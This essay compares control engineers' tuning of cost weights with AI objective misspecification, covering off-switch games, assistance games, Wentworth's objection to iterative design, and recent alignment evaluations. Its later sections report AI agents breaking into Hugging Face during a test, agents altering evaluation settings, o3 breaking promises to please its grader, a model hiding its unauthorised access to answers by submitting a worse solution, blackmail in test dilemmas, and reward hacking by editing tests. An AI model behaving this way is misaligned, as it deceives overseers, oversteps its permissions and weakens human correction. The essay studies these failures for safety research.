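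On this view, Russell defines the system too narrowly. The optimiser is one part of a larger process that includes the engineer, and the whole process already does what Russell recommends. The engineer is unsure at first which cost function to use, treats a bad response as evidence that the weights are wrong, and changes them. The optimiser only computes candidate gains, which reach the hardware after a person has accepted them. In flight, Holdridge even halved some of the gains the optimiser had computed for the helicopter.

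Machine learning works in a similar way. Most of the experts Booth and colleagues surveyed had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days of releasing it.

The objection also counts against Russell's exception, which is too narrow. Regulators work well with cost functions that are wrong even within the regulators' own small scope of action. The cart's cost function omits the wall 2 cm beyond the mark, but an engineer can still use that function to find a controller that stops the cart before it hits the wall.

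Part of this objection fails because Russell's claim is about methods and does not depend on what engineers believe. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Russell's research centre, wrote in a summary of the book for the Alignment Newsletter that the vast majority of research in AI and related fields, including control theory, assumes a definite, known objective. Researchers can make that assumption in their algorithms without believing they have written down what they want. Solving the Riccati equation requires numbers for Q and R, so an engineer who doubts every weight still has to supply them.

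### What happens after the tuning stops

The engineer's doubts are not part of the running controller's calculation. Suppose a cart has gains of 4 and 3.46, and someone holds it half a metre from the mark because a child is playing there. The controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² towards the mark, so a 10 kg cart pushes against the person's hand with a force of 20 N for as long as they hold it. The calculation cannot distinguish a person's correction from a gust of wind.

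The engineer would understand at once that the cart should not go there, but the engineer has finished the job, and the computer only applies the gains. Even a predictive controller, which computes its actions from the cost itself, does not check whether its weights are right.

Building uncertainty about the weights into the controller would not help by itself. Suppose the engineer thinks the right position weight is either 4 or 28, with equal probability, and is sure of the other two weights, q₂ = 4 and r = 1. The cost is linear in the weights, so the controller with the lowest expected cost is the one for the average position weight, 16. Its gains are again 4 and 3.46, the same as if the engineer had been certain of 16.

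Russell acknowledges that if a machine can never learn more about the objective, its uncertainty reduces to a single average objective. The uncertainty affects behaviour only when further evidence can arrive. Russell therefore argues that the main difference between the standard model and the proposed new one is that, in the new one, information about preferences flows from people to machines at "run-time".

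By that test, ordinary weight tuning belongs to the standard model, because information about preferences arrives only at design time. The car whose passenger can ask for a different driving style is an intermediate case. It receives information about preferences while in use, but between requests the controller treats its current weights as certain and doesn't prompt the passenger for more.

The regulator does not resist correction either, but only because its model contains no people and no off switch. Suppose a planner with weights of 1, 0 and 1 starts at rest 1 m from the mark, and its model includes a person who is about to cut the motor for 10 seconds. Standing still for those 10 seconds adds 10 to the cost, while the journey to the mark costs only 1.41. The planner would block the switch if it could do so at a cost of less than 10. Its cost function is the same quadratic one as before,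 and only the model and the available actions have changed.

### Which premises the practice weakens

Weight tuning weakens premise 3. Most regulators minimise a cost function that nobody thinks is exactly right, and they do no harm, so optimising a wrong objective is not dangerous in itself. A regulator can do little except act on the machine it controls. Its designers can see how it behaves before anyone depends on it, and if they dislike its behaviour, they can replace it without resistance.

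Russell limits the premise to capable machines, so regulators do not refute it, but they do show that much of the danger comes from the machines' capability and from people's inability to intervene, as Wiener's wording already implied.

Weight tuning strengthens premise 2, because it shows that engineers with a simple machine, a good model and decades of experience still struggle to write down what they want. Replacing the quadratic cost with separate specifications does not solve the problem, because these also leave out things the engineers want. Mahinzaeim and Mehran, for example, met all four of their targets almost exactly, but the motor oscillated badly.

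Premise 1 is true of the running controller but not of the project around it, so Russell's conclusion is too broad for a machine like the cart. A bumper that cuts the power on contact would protect a person on the track more simply than any reasoning about human preferences, and the controller could keep its fixed gains. But this works only because the designers can foresee the danger and the cart can't get around the bumper. For a machine with many more ways to act, weight tuning gives no reason to think fixed weights are safe once the engineer has left. Whether the engineer could keep such a machine safe by continuing to revise it is a separate question.

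### Treating the written reward as evidence

Engineers can pass their doubts about an objective on to the machine by telling it how people chose that objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret that evidence based on the situations the designer had in mind.

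Their example is a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Its designer, Alice, expects only grass and dirt, and tests the reward on maps with nothing else. The robot later meets lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it, because Alice never wrote a penalty for lava. A robot that knows about the tests can reason that any penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so it can't tell from the missing penalty whether she wants it to avoid lava.

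Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this reasoning into a probability model:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible true rewards, and updates them using this model and Bayes' rule.

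The assumption fits weight tuning well. As Shah observes, a reward that designers reach by trial and error mainly shows which behaviour they liked in the places where they tested it. On this reading, the revised cart's weights of 64, 4 and 0.25 show only that settling in 1.1 s with hardly any overshoot was good on the test track.

The penalties (2p + v)² and (2p − v)² give the same motion until the controller has to plan over a short horizon. A controller using the same approach could flag that the designer's tests gave it no evidence for choosing between them.

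#### A person on the track

Suppose the engineer tuned the cart on an empty track with weights of 1, 0 and 1, and now someone is standing between the cart and the mark. The cart is at rest 1 m from the mark and can either drive on or wait 10 seconds for the person to leave. Let h be the true penalty for hitting the person, and ignore the collision's effect on the cart's motion. No test run involved a person, so every value of h fits the engineer's choice of weights equally well. The table shows the total cost for three values of h.

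| True penalty h | Drive on | Wait 10 s, then drive |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −98.6 | 11.4 |
| 0 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 101.4 | 11.4 |
| Average of the three | 1.4 | 11.4 |

A cart that treats the written cost as complete uses the second row and drives on. A cart that gives the three values equal probability and minimises the average cost also drives on, because the average penalty is zero, so its uncertainty again has no effect on the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add *risk-averse planning*, in which the robot chooses the plan with the best worst case. The worst-case cost is 101.4 for driving on and 11.4 for waiting, so the cart waits.

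An engineer could exclude the first row in advance, because it would mean that the engineer wanted the cart to hit people. The average penalty over the other two rows is 50, so the cart would then wait even without special caution. The cart's behavior therefore depends heavily on the prior, which someone has to supply, just as someone had to supply Q and R.

The cart also has to detect that something is different, and neither its position nor its velocity shows whether anyone is on the track. In the harder version of the lava experiment, the robot received 50 measurements for each square, with no label for lava. When the designer's reward was a simple function of those measurements, the robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the reward literally. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because the classifier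 could label lava as the target.

Risk-averse planning makes a robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even things that are harmless or valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. Similarly, the cart might wait forever in front of a harmless strip of tape. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important.

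Their model of the designer is also simple and doesn't allow for systematic mistakes. Most participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment made such a mistake by judging states one at a time instead of considering the total reward. A robot that assumed its designer made only random errors could draw the wrong conclusions from a reward designed this way.

### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, a robot keeps learning about the objective while it works. The game has two players, a person and the robot, who receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with a prior over the possibilities and updates it by watching what the person does. Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the person can respond to the robot, for instance by doing something slightly inefficient to teach it.

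*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game of this kind to study when a robot would let people turn it off. The robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or press the off switch.

For example, suppose the robot assigns a 90% probability to the action being worth 10 to the person and a 10% probability to it being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the person always judges correctly, they will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The table compares this robot with one that assigns a 100% probability to the action being worth 4.

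| What the robot believes | Act at once | Switch off | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs 20% of the time | Wait, person errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or −50 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Exactly 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The certain robot never gains by waiting, and it loses if the person might make a mistake. The uncertain robot gains a lot by waiting, unless the person makes mistakes more than about 36% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, if the person never makes mistakes, the robot never has a reason to disable the switch and has a positive reason to keep it whenever the action might be either good or bad.

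An optimiser in a weight-tuning project always waits for the engineer, because it cannot act without them. The game is about what would make a machine choose to wait when it had alternatives.

#### When deference fails

Whether a robot should defer to a person depends on the person's competence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people sometimes err, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to keep its off switch. It isn't always sufficient, as the last column of the table shows.

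*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot may have reason to avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational, if each has information the other lacks. The robot can always defer to a person who knows everything relevant, but few people supervising a capable machine would know that much.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown instruction to the game and lets the robot block or cause its own shutdown. It requires that the robot's preferences about its task not depend on whether it has received the instruction, and vice versa. Otherwise the robot might gain by influencing the instruction.

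Shah points out that the original game ends after one decision. In a longer game, a robot might do better by disabling the switch, doing nothing risky, and watching until it understood why the person wanted to press it. Shah considers that outcome unattractive but not catastrophic; the serious failures come from a robot's confidence in a wrong reward.

Ryan Carey and Eliezer Yudkowsky both concentrate on those failures. Carey showed that a robot with wrong beliefs about the reward may ignore a shutdown instruction. Carey argues that an off switch is a last resort, so it should work even when those beliefs are wrong. Yudkowsky argues that a robot will eventually learn everything it can and then optimise the average of the remaining possibilities. This is the same averaging that turned position weights of 4 and 28 into 16, and it leaves the robot with what amounts to a fixed objective.

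Shah replies that a robot whose beliefs were accurate by then would already know that people do not want to die, so the remaining average would be harmless. The robot's safety then depends on whether it ever considered the right hypothesis. Russell answers that the robot should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero, and should add new hypotheses when the existing ones explain people's behaviour badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle, but that it may take too much computation and that it is unclear how it would handle changing preferences.

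Human engineers have an advantage over a robot that updates a prior, because they can revise a design without listing every possible mistake beforehand. Holdridge could stop his helicopter from rolling by removing a gain, even though the effect was missing from his model. The robot can only move probability between the possibilities it already has.

Other objections concern the idea of a true objective. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values have no common measure. If he is right, a person may have no utility function for the robot to discover, and uncertainty about which function is correct does not cover that possibility. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) object that people can want things that are not good. They agree with Russell that uncertainty is essential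 but think machines should also reason about which ends are worth pursuing.

Weight tuning partly avoids Berlin's problem, because an engineer and a customer can settle on an acceptable cart without a consistent ranking of all possible carts.

#### Recent progress

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings. Planning while uncertain about the goal is computationally very hard, and the robot also needs an accurate model of how people behave. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) were the first to solve a large assistance game. Their assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

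A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most blocks it placed by guessing were wrong and reduced its reward. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the goal and the player's next actions, and used its predictions to plan ahead. With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert saved only about four actions. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert.

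The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke a single block, the assistant removed the other extra blocks. A regulator would have treated the broken block as a disturbance and put it back.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found that people cannot always correct a robot that learns from them. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to make one of two shapes. The next block has to go at the side for the first shape, but can go at the side or on top for the second, an L. The robot uses inverse optimal control, which here means that it assumes the person acts as if working alone. If it initially gives the first shape a probability of 20%, seeing the person place a block at the side raises this only to 33%, so it builds the L whatever the person does. The same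 happens whenever the first shape's initial probability is below one third.

A robot avoids the problem if it treats people's moves as chosen to be informative. Someone who wanted the L could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so a block at the side is evidence for the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a special class of games, this reasoning identifies the goal in a single step and takes little computation.

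*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the person and the assistant earn on average at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a higher share. The preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do. The result also assumes that the assistant sees the reward from each round, which a real assistant often could not measure.

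People still choose a fixed objective when they train such assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues gave a point for every correct block and took one away for every wrong one, and their training method has five more weights to balance its aims. The finished assistant is uncertain which house the player wants, but it takes as given that a misplaced block matters as much as a correct one.

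## When does iteration fix a misspecified objective?

An objective is misspecified if optimising it produces behaviour its designers do not want. Iteration can fix this if the designers notice the fault in time and the next version removes the fault instead of hiding it. Both conditions usually hold in control engineering. For current AI systems, the evidence is mixed. Developers have caught some faults before release, but in one experiment a model's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed that honesty earned a reward.

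### Changing the objective when problems appear

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public Facebook thread from 2019 in which Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued about this with Russell. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an article saying that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover.

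LeCun agreed that good objectives are hard to design, and his remedy was "a mechanism through which objectives can be changed quickly when issues surface". Facebook, for example, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. LeCun expected mistakes, as with early jetliners that lost their wings, but thought machines would be easier to correct than people or companies, because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly, while laws can only reward or punish a company from outside.

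LeCun then said the two sides probably agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. They still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change.

Russell thought the Facebook example supported the opposite conclusion. The company had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. It reset the objective, but presumably to another fixed one. Both readings are fair, because iteration did work, but only after the wrong objective had operated on an enormous scale.

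Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who was moderating between them, worried that more powerful agents would leave people little time or warning to react. As agents become more powerful, they can exploit gaps in their objectives more easily, and each gap does more harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give a broader reason for confidence in iteration. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but are not treated as a separate species. If AI's effects arrive gradually, people should have time to correct bad objectives, as they corrected faults in earlier technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens summarizes their policy as resilience, with a warning that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. The post accepts that the effects may be gradual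 but rejects the idea that controlling AI needs no technical breakthroughs.

Extra time helps only if people can see what is wrong, which is where the strongest objection to iteration begins.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, agrees with LeCun that people can probably fix a problem if they can see it and iterate on it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he concludes that the danger lies mostly in cases where iteration fails. Two well-known causes of failure are a sudden jump in capability, which leaves no second try, and a system that behaves well to deceive its overseers, but the essay is mainly about more ordinary failures.

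One way iteration can fail is by hiding problems. Suppose a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and they stop their programs from reporting errors. The dashboard improves, but customers have the same trouble as before. Wentworth thinks the same thing happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where training favours the answers that people rate highly. This training fixes some problems but also favours behaviour whose faults the raters overlook.

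Suppose a model has 100 visible faults, and training against them removes 70 and hides 30. The model has improved, but its testers now see no faults and have no reason to continue. Whether the testers are better off depends on how much harm the 30 hidden faults can do and whether some other test would find them.

Wentworth calls this method uniquely bad because it actively breaks the loop. That seems too strong, because any search that keeps the best-scoring candidates favours those whose flaws the judge misses. An engineer who tries 50 sets of weights on one inaccurate model has a mild version of the same problem.

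Iteration also fails when people don't know what to look for. Someone might ask an AI for a cheap fusion generator and get one that works, but never ask whether it is easy to turn into a bomb. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test would have revealed the damage it did over decades.

Finally, some goals are hard to measure. In an example Wentworth takes from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, a campaigner can learn by trial and error how to make Bob vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he *should*. Wentworth concludes that trial and error is not enough for figuring out what people want.

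Weight tuning shows that iteration can sometimes fix a misspecified objective. Engineers often discover what they want by looking at a response they dislike, then adjust the weights. But they can easily see an oscillation on a graph, while bad advice to Bob may be harder to recognize.

#### Is a passed test evidence?

The alignment researcher Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, meaning that it accepts and supports human correction. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms (2025) asks whether a careful team could start with a roughly corrigible AI and iterate towards a fully corrigible one. Harms thinks the attempt would be reckless and would probably fail, but disputes that anyone can know this in advance.

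Harms sorts Wentworth's problems into three groups and, thinking aloud, guesses how likely each is to ruin the project: 25% for jumps in capability, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about the goal. If the three are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. If confusion were only 50% likely to be fatal, the chance of success would be about 19%.

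In the comments, Wentworth objects that training rewards a system's outputs, not how it thinks, so a system might score better by pretending to search itself for flaws than by actually searching. Harms compares this to teaching algebra, where a pupil who gets the right answer might be cheating, but harder questions and closer supervision make that less likely, and each passed test is some evidence that the pupil has learned. Wentworth replies that people who use something easy to measure as a proxy for something hard to measure usually misunderstand how the two are related.

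Both positions make sense in terms of probabilities. Suppose a system is equally likely to be sincere or faking, and a sincere one passes each test 99% of the time and a faking one 90%. Each pass multiplies the odds of sincerity by 1.1. After ten independent passes the probability of sincerity is 72%, and after 50 it is 99%. But if a faking system also passes 99% of the time, the probability stays at 50% however many tests the system passes. Similar tests are also far from independent, because a trick that works on one often works on the others.

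### Five conditions from control practice

Revising the weights of a regulator usually works because five conditions hold, at least roughly:

- *Faults show before they do serious harm.* Bad weights spoil a simulated flight before anyone boards the helicopter.
- *Tests resemble use.* The model is accurate enough for a good simulated response to predict a reasonable real one.
- *The judge is independent of what the optimiser minimises.* The engineer checks overshoot, which does not appear in the cost.
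- *Small changes in the objective have small effects.* The optimal gains vary continuously with the weights.
- *The system does not act on the process that revises it.* A regulator cannot influence the engineer's opinion of it.

None of these conditions requires a correct objective. They hold to varying degrees, and a weakness in one makes the others more important. Control engineering sometimes fails to meet them too. Before the Gripen crash in Stockholm, pilots had moved the stick less in the simulator than in real flight. In the crash itself, the cockpit warning came only after the aircraft was out of control.

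### Faults that show in time

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October 2026 (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026), but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model. The company explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stays within the scope people have authorised and whether it reports what it has done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

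This is the process LeCun described, and it worked earlier here than with the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew only after release. But comparing a model with its predecessor mainly reveals what has got worse, so it can miss a fault that both models share.

Other faults have shown up late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not find out until a week later. The company then paused training new models for two weeks, added monitoring and isolated its test environments more thoroughly.

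These agents did real harm during a test, so withholding a model from the public is not enough. OpenAI describes monitoring all of the earlier GPT-6 Astra's activity, including its written reasoning, and running an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use.

### Tests that resemble use

A developer can make a model pass a particular test by training it on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines what else such training changes. Its tests put Anthropic's model Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

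The team generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that avoided the bad option. They also tried training on responses that discussed the ethical reasons for avoiding it. In a separate set of training conversations, a user rather than the AI faced an ethical problem, and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
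| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more dilemmas | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good on this test alone. The team also ran a broader automated audit with situations unlike the training dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on the similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

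Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A control engineer would have the same problem if they tuned a regulator for one test manoeuvre and then used the same manoeuvre to certify it.

The original fault had a similar cause. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary conversation, but the test had the model act on its own with software tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use there. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

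These results are good evidence that iteration can work when a team keeps some tests out of training. The team noticed that the obvious fix was too narrow and found a better one. But a separate test loses some of its value each time developers use it to choose between methods, because they tend to keep methods that happen to do well on it. The audit also covered a limited set of situations, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

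Anthropic has had AI agents develop fixes for ten alignment failures, which could make each round of revision much faster. It cautions that its evaluations are only proxies for real misalignment, and it did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Test quality matters more when revision is faster, because an automated search will also find gaps in the tests faster.

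A cart moves in the same way on a test track as anywhere else with the same physics, but a developer cannot assume that a model will behave the same way in and out of tests if it can tell the two apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives a hand-picked example in which GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, had to choose between a coding style that users wanted and one that its grader wanted. It treated the choice as a test and wrote the code in the users' style. One example does not show how often this happens, or that the model would have chosen differently outside a test.

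### An independent judge

LeCun pointed out in 2019 that engineers trained AI systems in advance to optimise an objective, and that the systems then did their tasks without regard to it. The cart works this way because its computer stores only two gains. A language model also runs without its reward function, but during training it may have learned what its grader tends to reward, and it can then act on that.

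Ordinary tests have trouble distinguishing a model that optimizes for the grader's approval from one that does what its developers intend, because both will be honest if the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The team did not state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise this as a test and respond as it thought the testers wanted.

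The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its work. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
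|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

After further training, the model's honesty depended much more on what it thought earned a reward, as the middle column shows. A developer who saw only the last column, where broken promises fell from 24% to 9%, would think that the training had made the model more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

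Højmark and colleagues also used choices with no ethical content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. For each of four versions of o3, they trained 36 copies with different beliefs about who preferred what. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. When the documents described opposing preferences between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the balance between the two changed comparatively little.

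This method partly answers Wentworth's complaint that behaviour reveals nothing about motives, because it changes a model's belief and measures the effect. The team tested it on three models, each of which it had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four sets of tasks. The team attributes this mainly to weak training of that model. A sceptic could reasonably object that the team already knew the right answer, which made the unexpected result easier to explain away.

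The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, so they do not show how the released model, which did have safety training, would behave. But they show that a judge can lose its independence even if nobody puts its criterion into the reward, because a model that guesses what a new test rewards can adapt to it. With GPT-4o, by contrast, the same kind of user ratings influenced both the reward and the release decision.

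Retraining may not help either. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that training against misbehaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what earns a reward. The developers would then see the fault disappear from their tests, as on Wentworth's dashboard.

### Small changes and sudden shifts

The best-known early study of abrupt changes is *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). Pan and colleagues trained agents of varying capability on deliberately flawed rewards. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but less of the true one, sometimes after a sudden change in behaviour. In one traffic simulation where the flawed reward was average speed, agents with larger networks learned to stop a car on the slip road, blocking those behind it, so that traffic already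 on the motorway could go faster.

An example shows how gradual progress can produce such a jump. Suppose an agent can do a job for a reward of 10, or tamper with the measurement, which gives a reward of 15 if the tampering succeeds and nothing if it fails. The job is worth 10 to the designer and tampering is worth nothing. The agent chooses whichever has the higher expected reward.

| Chance that tampering succeeds | Expected reward from tampering | Agent's choice | Reward the agent expects | Value to the designer |
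|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | do the job | 10 | 10 |
| 65% | 9.75 | do the job | 10 | 10 |
| 70% | 10.5 | tamper | 10.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 13.5 | tamper | 13.5 | 0 |

As the agent's chance of tampering successfully rises from 65% to 70%, the designer loses everything, but the reward goes up slightly, so a graph of the reward would suggest steady progress. A small revision can also have a large benefit. At 70%, reducing the reward for tampering from 15 to 14 lowers its expected value to 9.8, and the agent goes back to the job. That fix lasts until the chance of success passes 71%, whereas a regulator's gains have no such threshold.

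A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can lead to misalignment in other situations. Højmark and colleagues cite this study and tested two models that had learned to pass programming tests by editing the tests. They measured how far each model's coding style shifted towards the grader's supposed preference. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift was 86 percentage points in the version that had learned to edit tests, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2. The documents in this experiment never mentioned editing tests, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to edit them.

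None of this shows that current models usually change suddenly. o3's preference for the grader rose over the whole training run, but four versions are too few to distinguish a steady rise from a jump. In practice, developers cannot predict the size of an effect from the size of a revision. When Kutasov and colleagues prepared the advice data without the step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's principles better, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Leaving out a similar step that improved the questions made hardly any difference.

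### Systems that act on their own revision

In the 2019 thread, Russell illustrated the off-switch argument with a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. LeCun answered that designers would have to be very stupid not to include safeguards in the objective, and that they could add more as problems appeared. But designers can add safeguards later only if the robot has not already prevented them from changing its objective, and the safeguard against that has to work from the start.

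Current systems have not stopped their developers from revising them, but some have interfered with the evidence that guides those revisions. In July 2026, AI agents altered the settings of evaluations at OpenAI. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 looked for or read the grading program in up to a third of runs on some tests. They also describe a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

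Developers can block many of these routes with ordinary security, for example by keeping the grading program on a computer that the model cannot reach. Influence through the human judges is harder to block. Harms gives the example of an AI that helps researchers clarify what corrigibility means. Training it to be useful in these discussions also trains it to be persuasive, so it could lead the researchers towards its own flawed idea of corrigibility without intending to deceive them. Harms suggests having other software paraphrase the AI's arguments before a panel of sceptical people reads them. That might remove persuasive wording, but the panel would still have to recognise when an argument is wrong.
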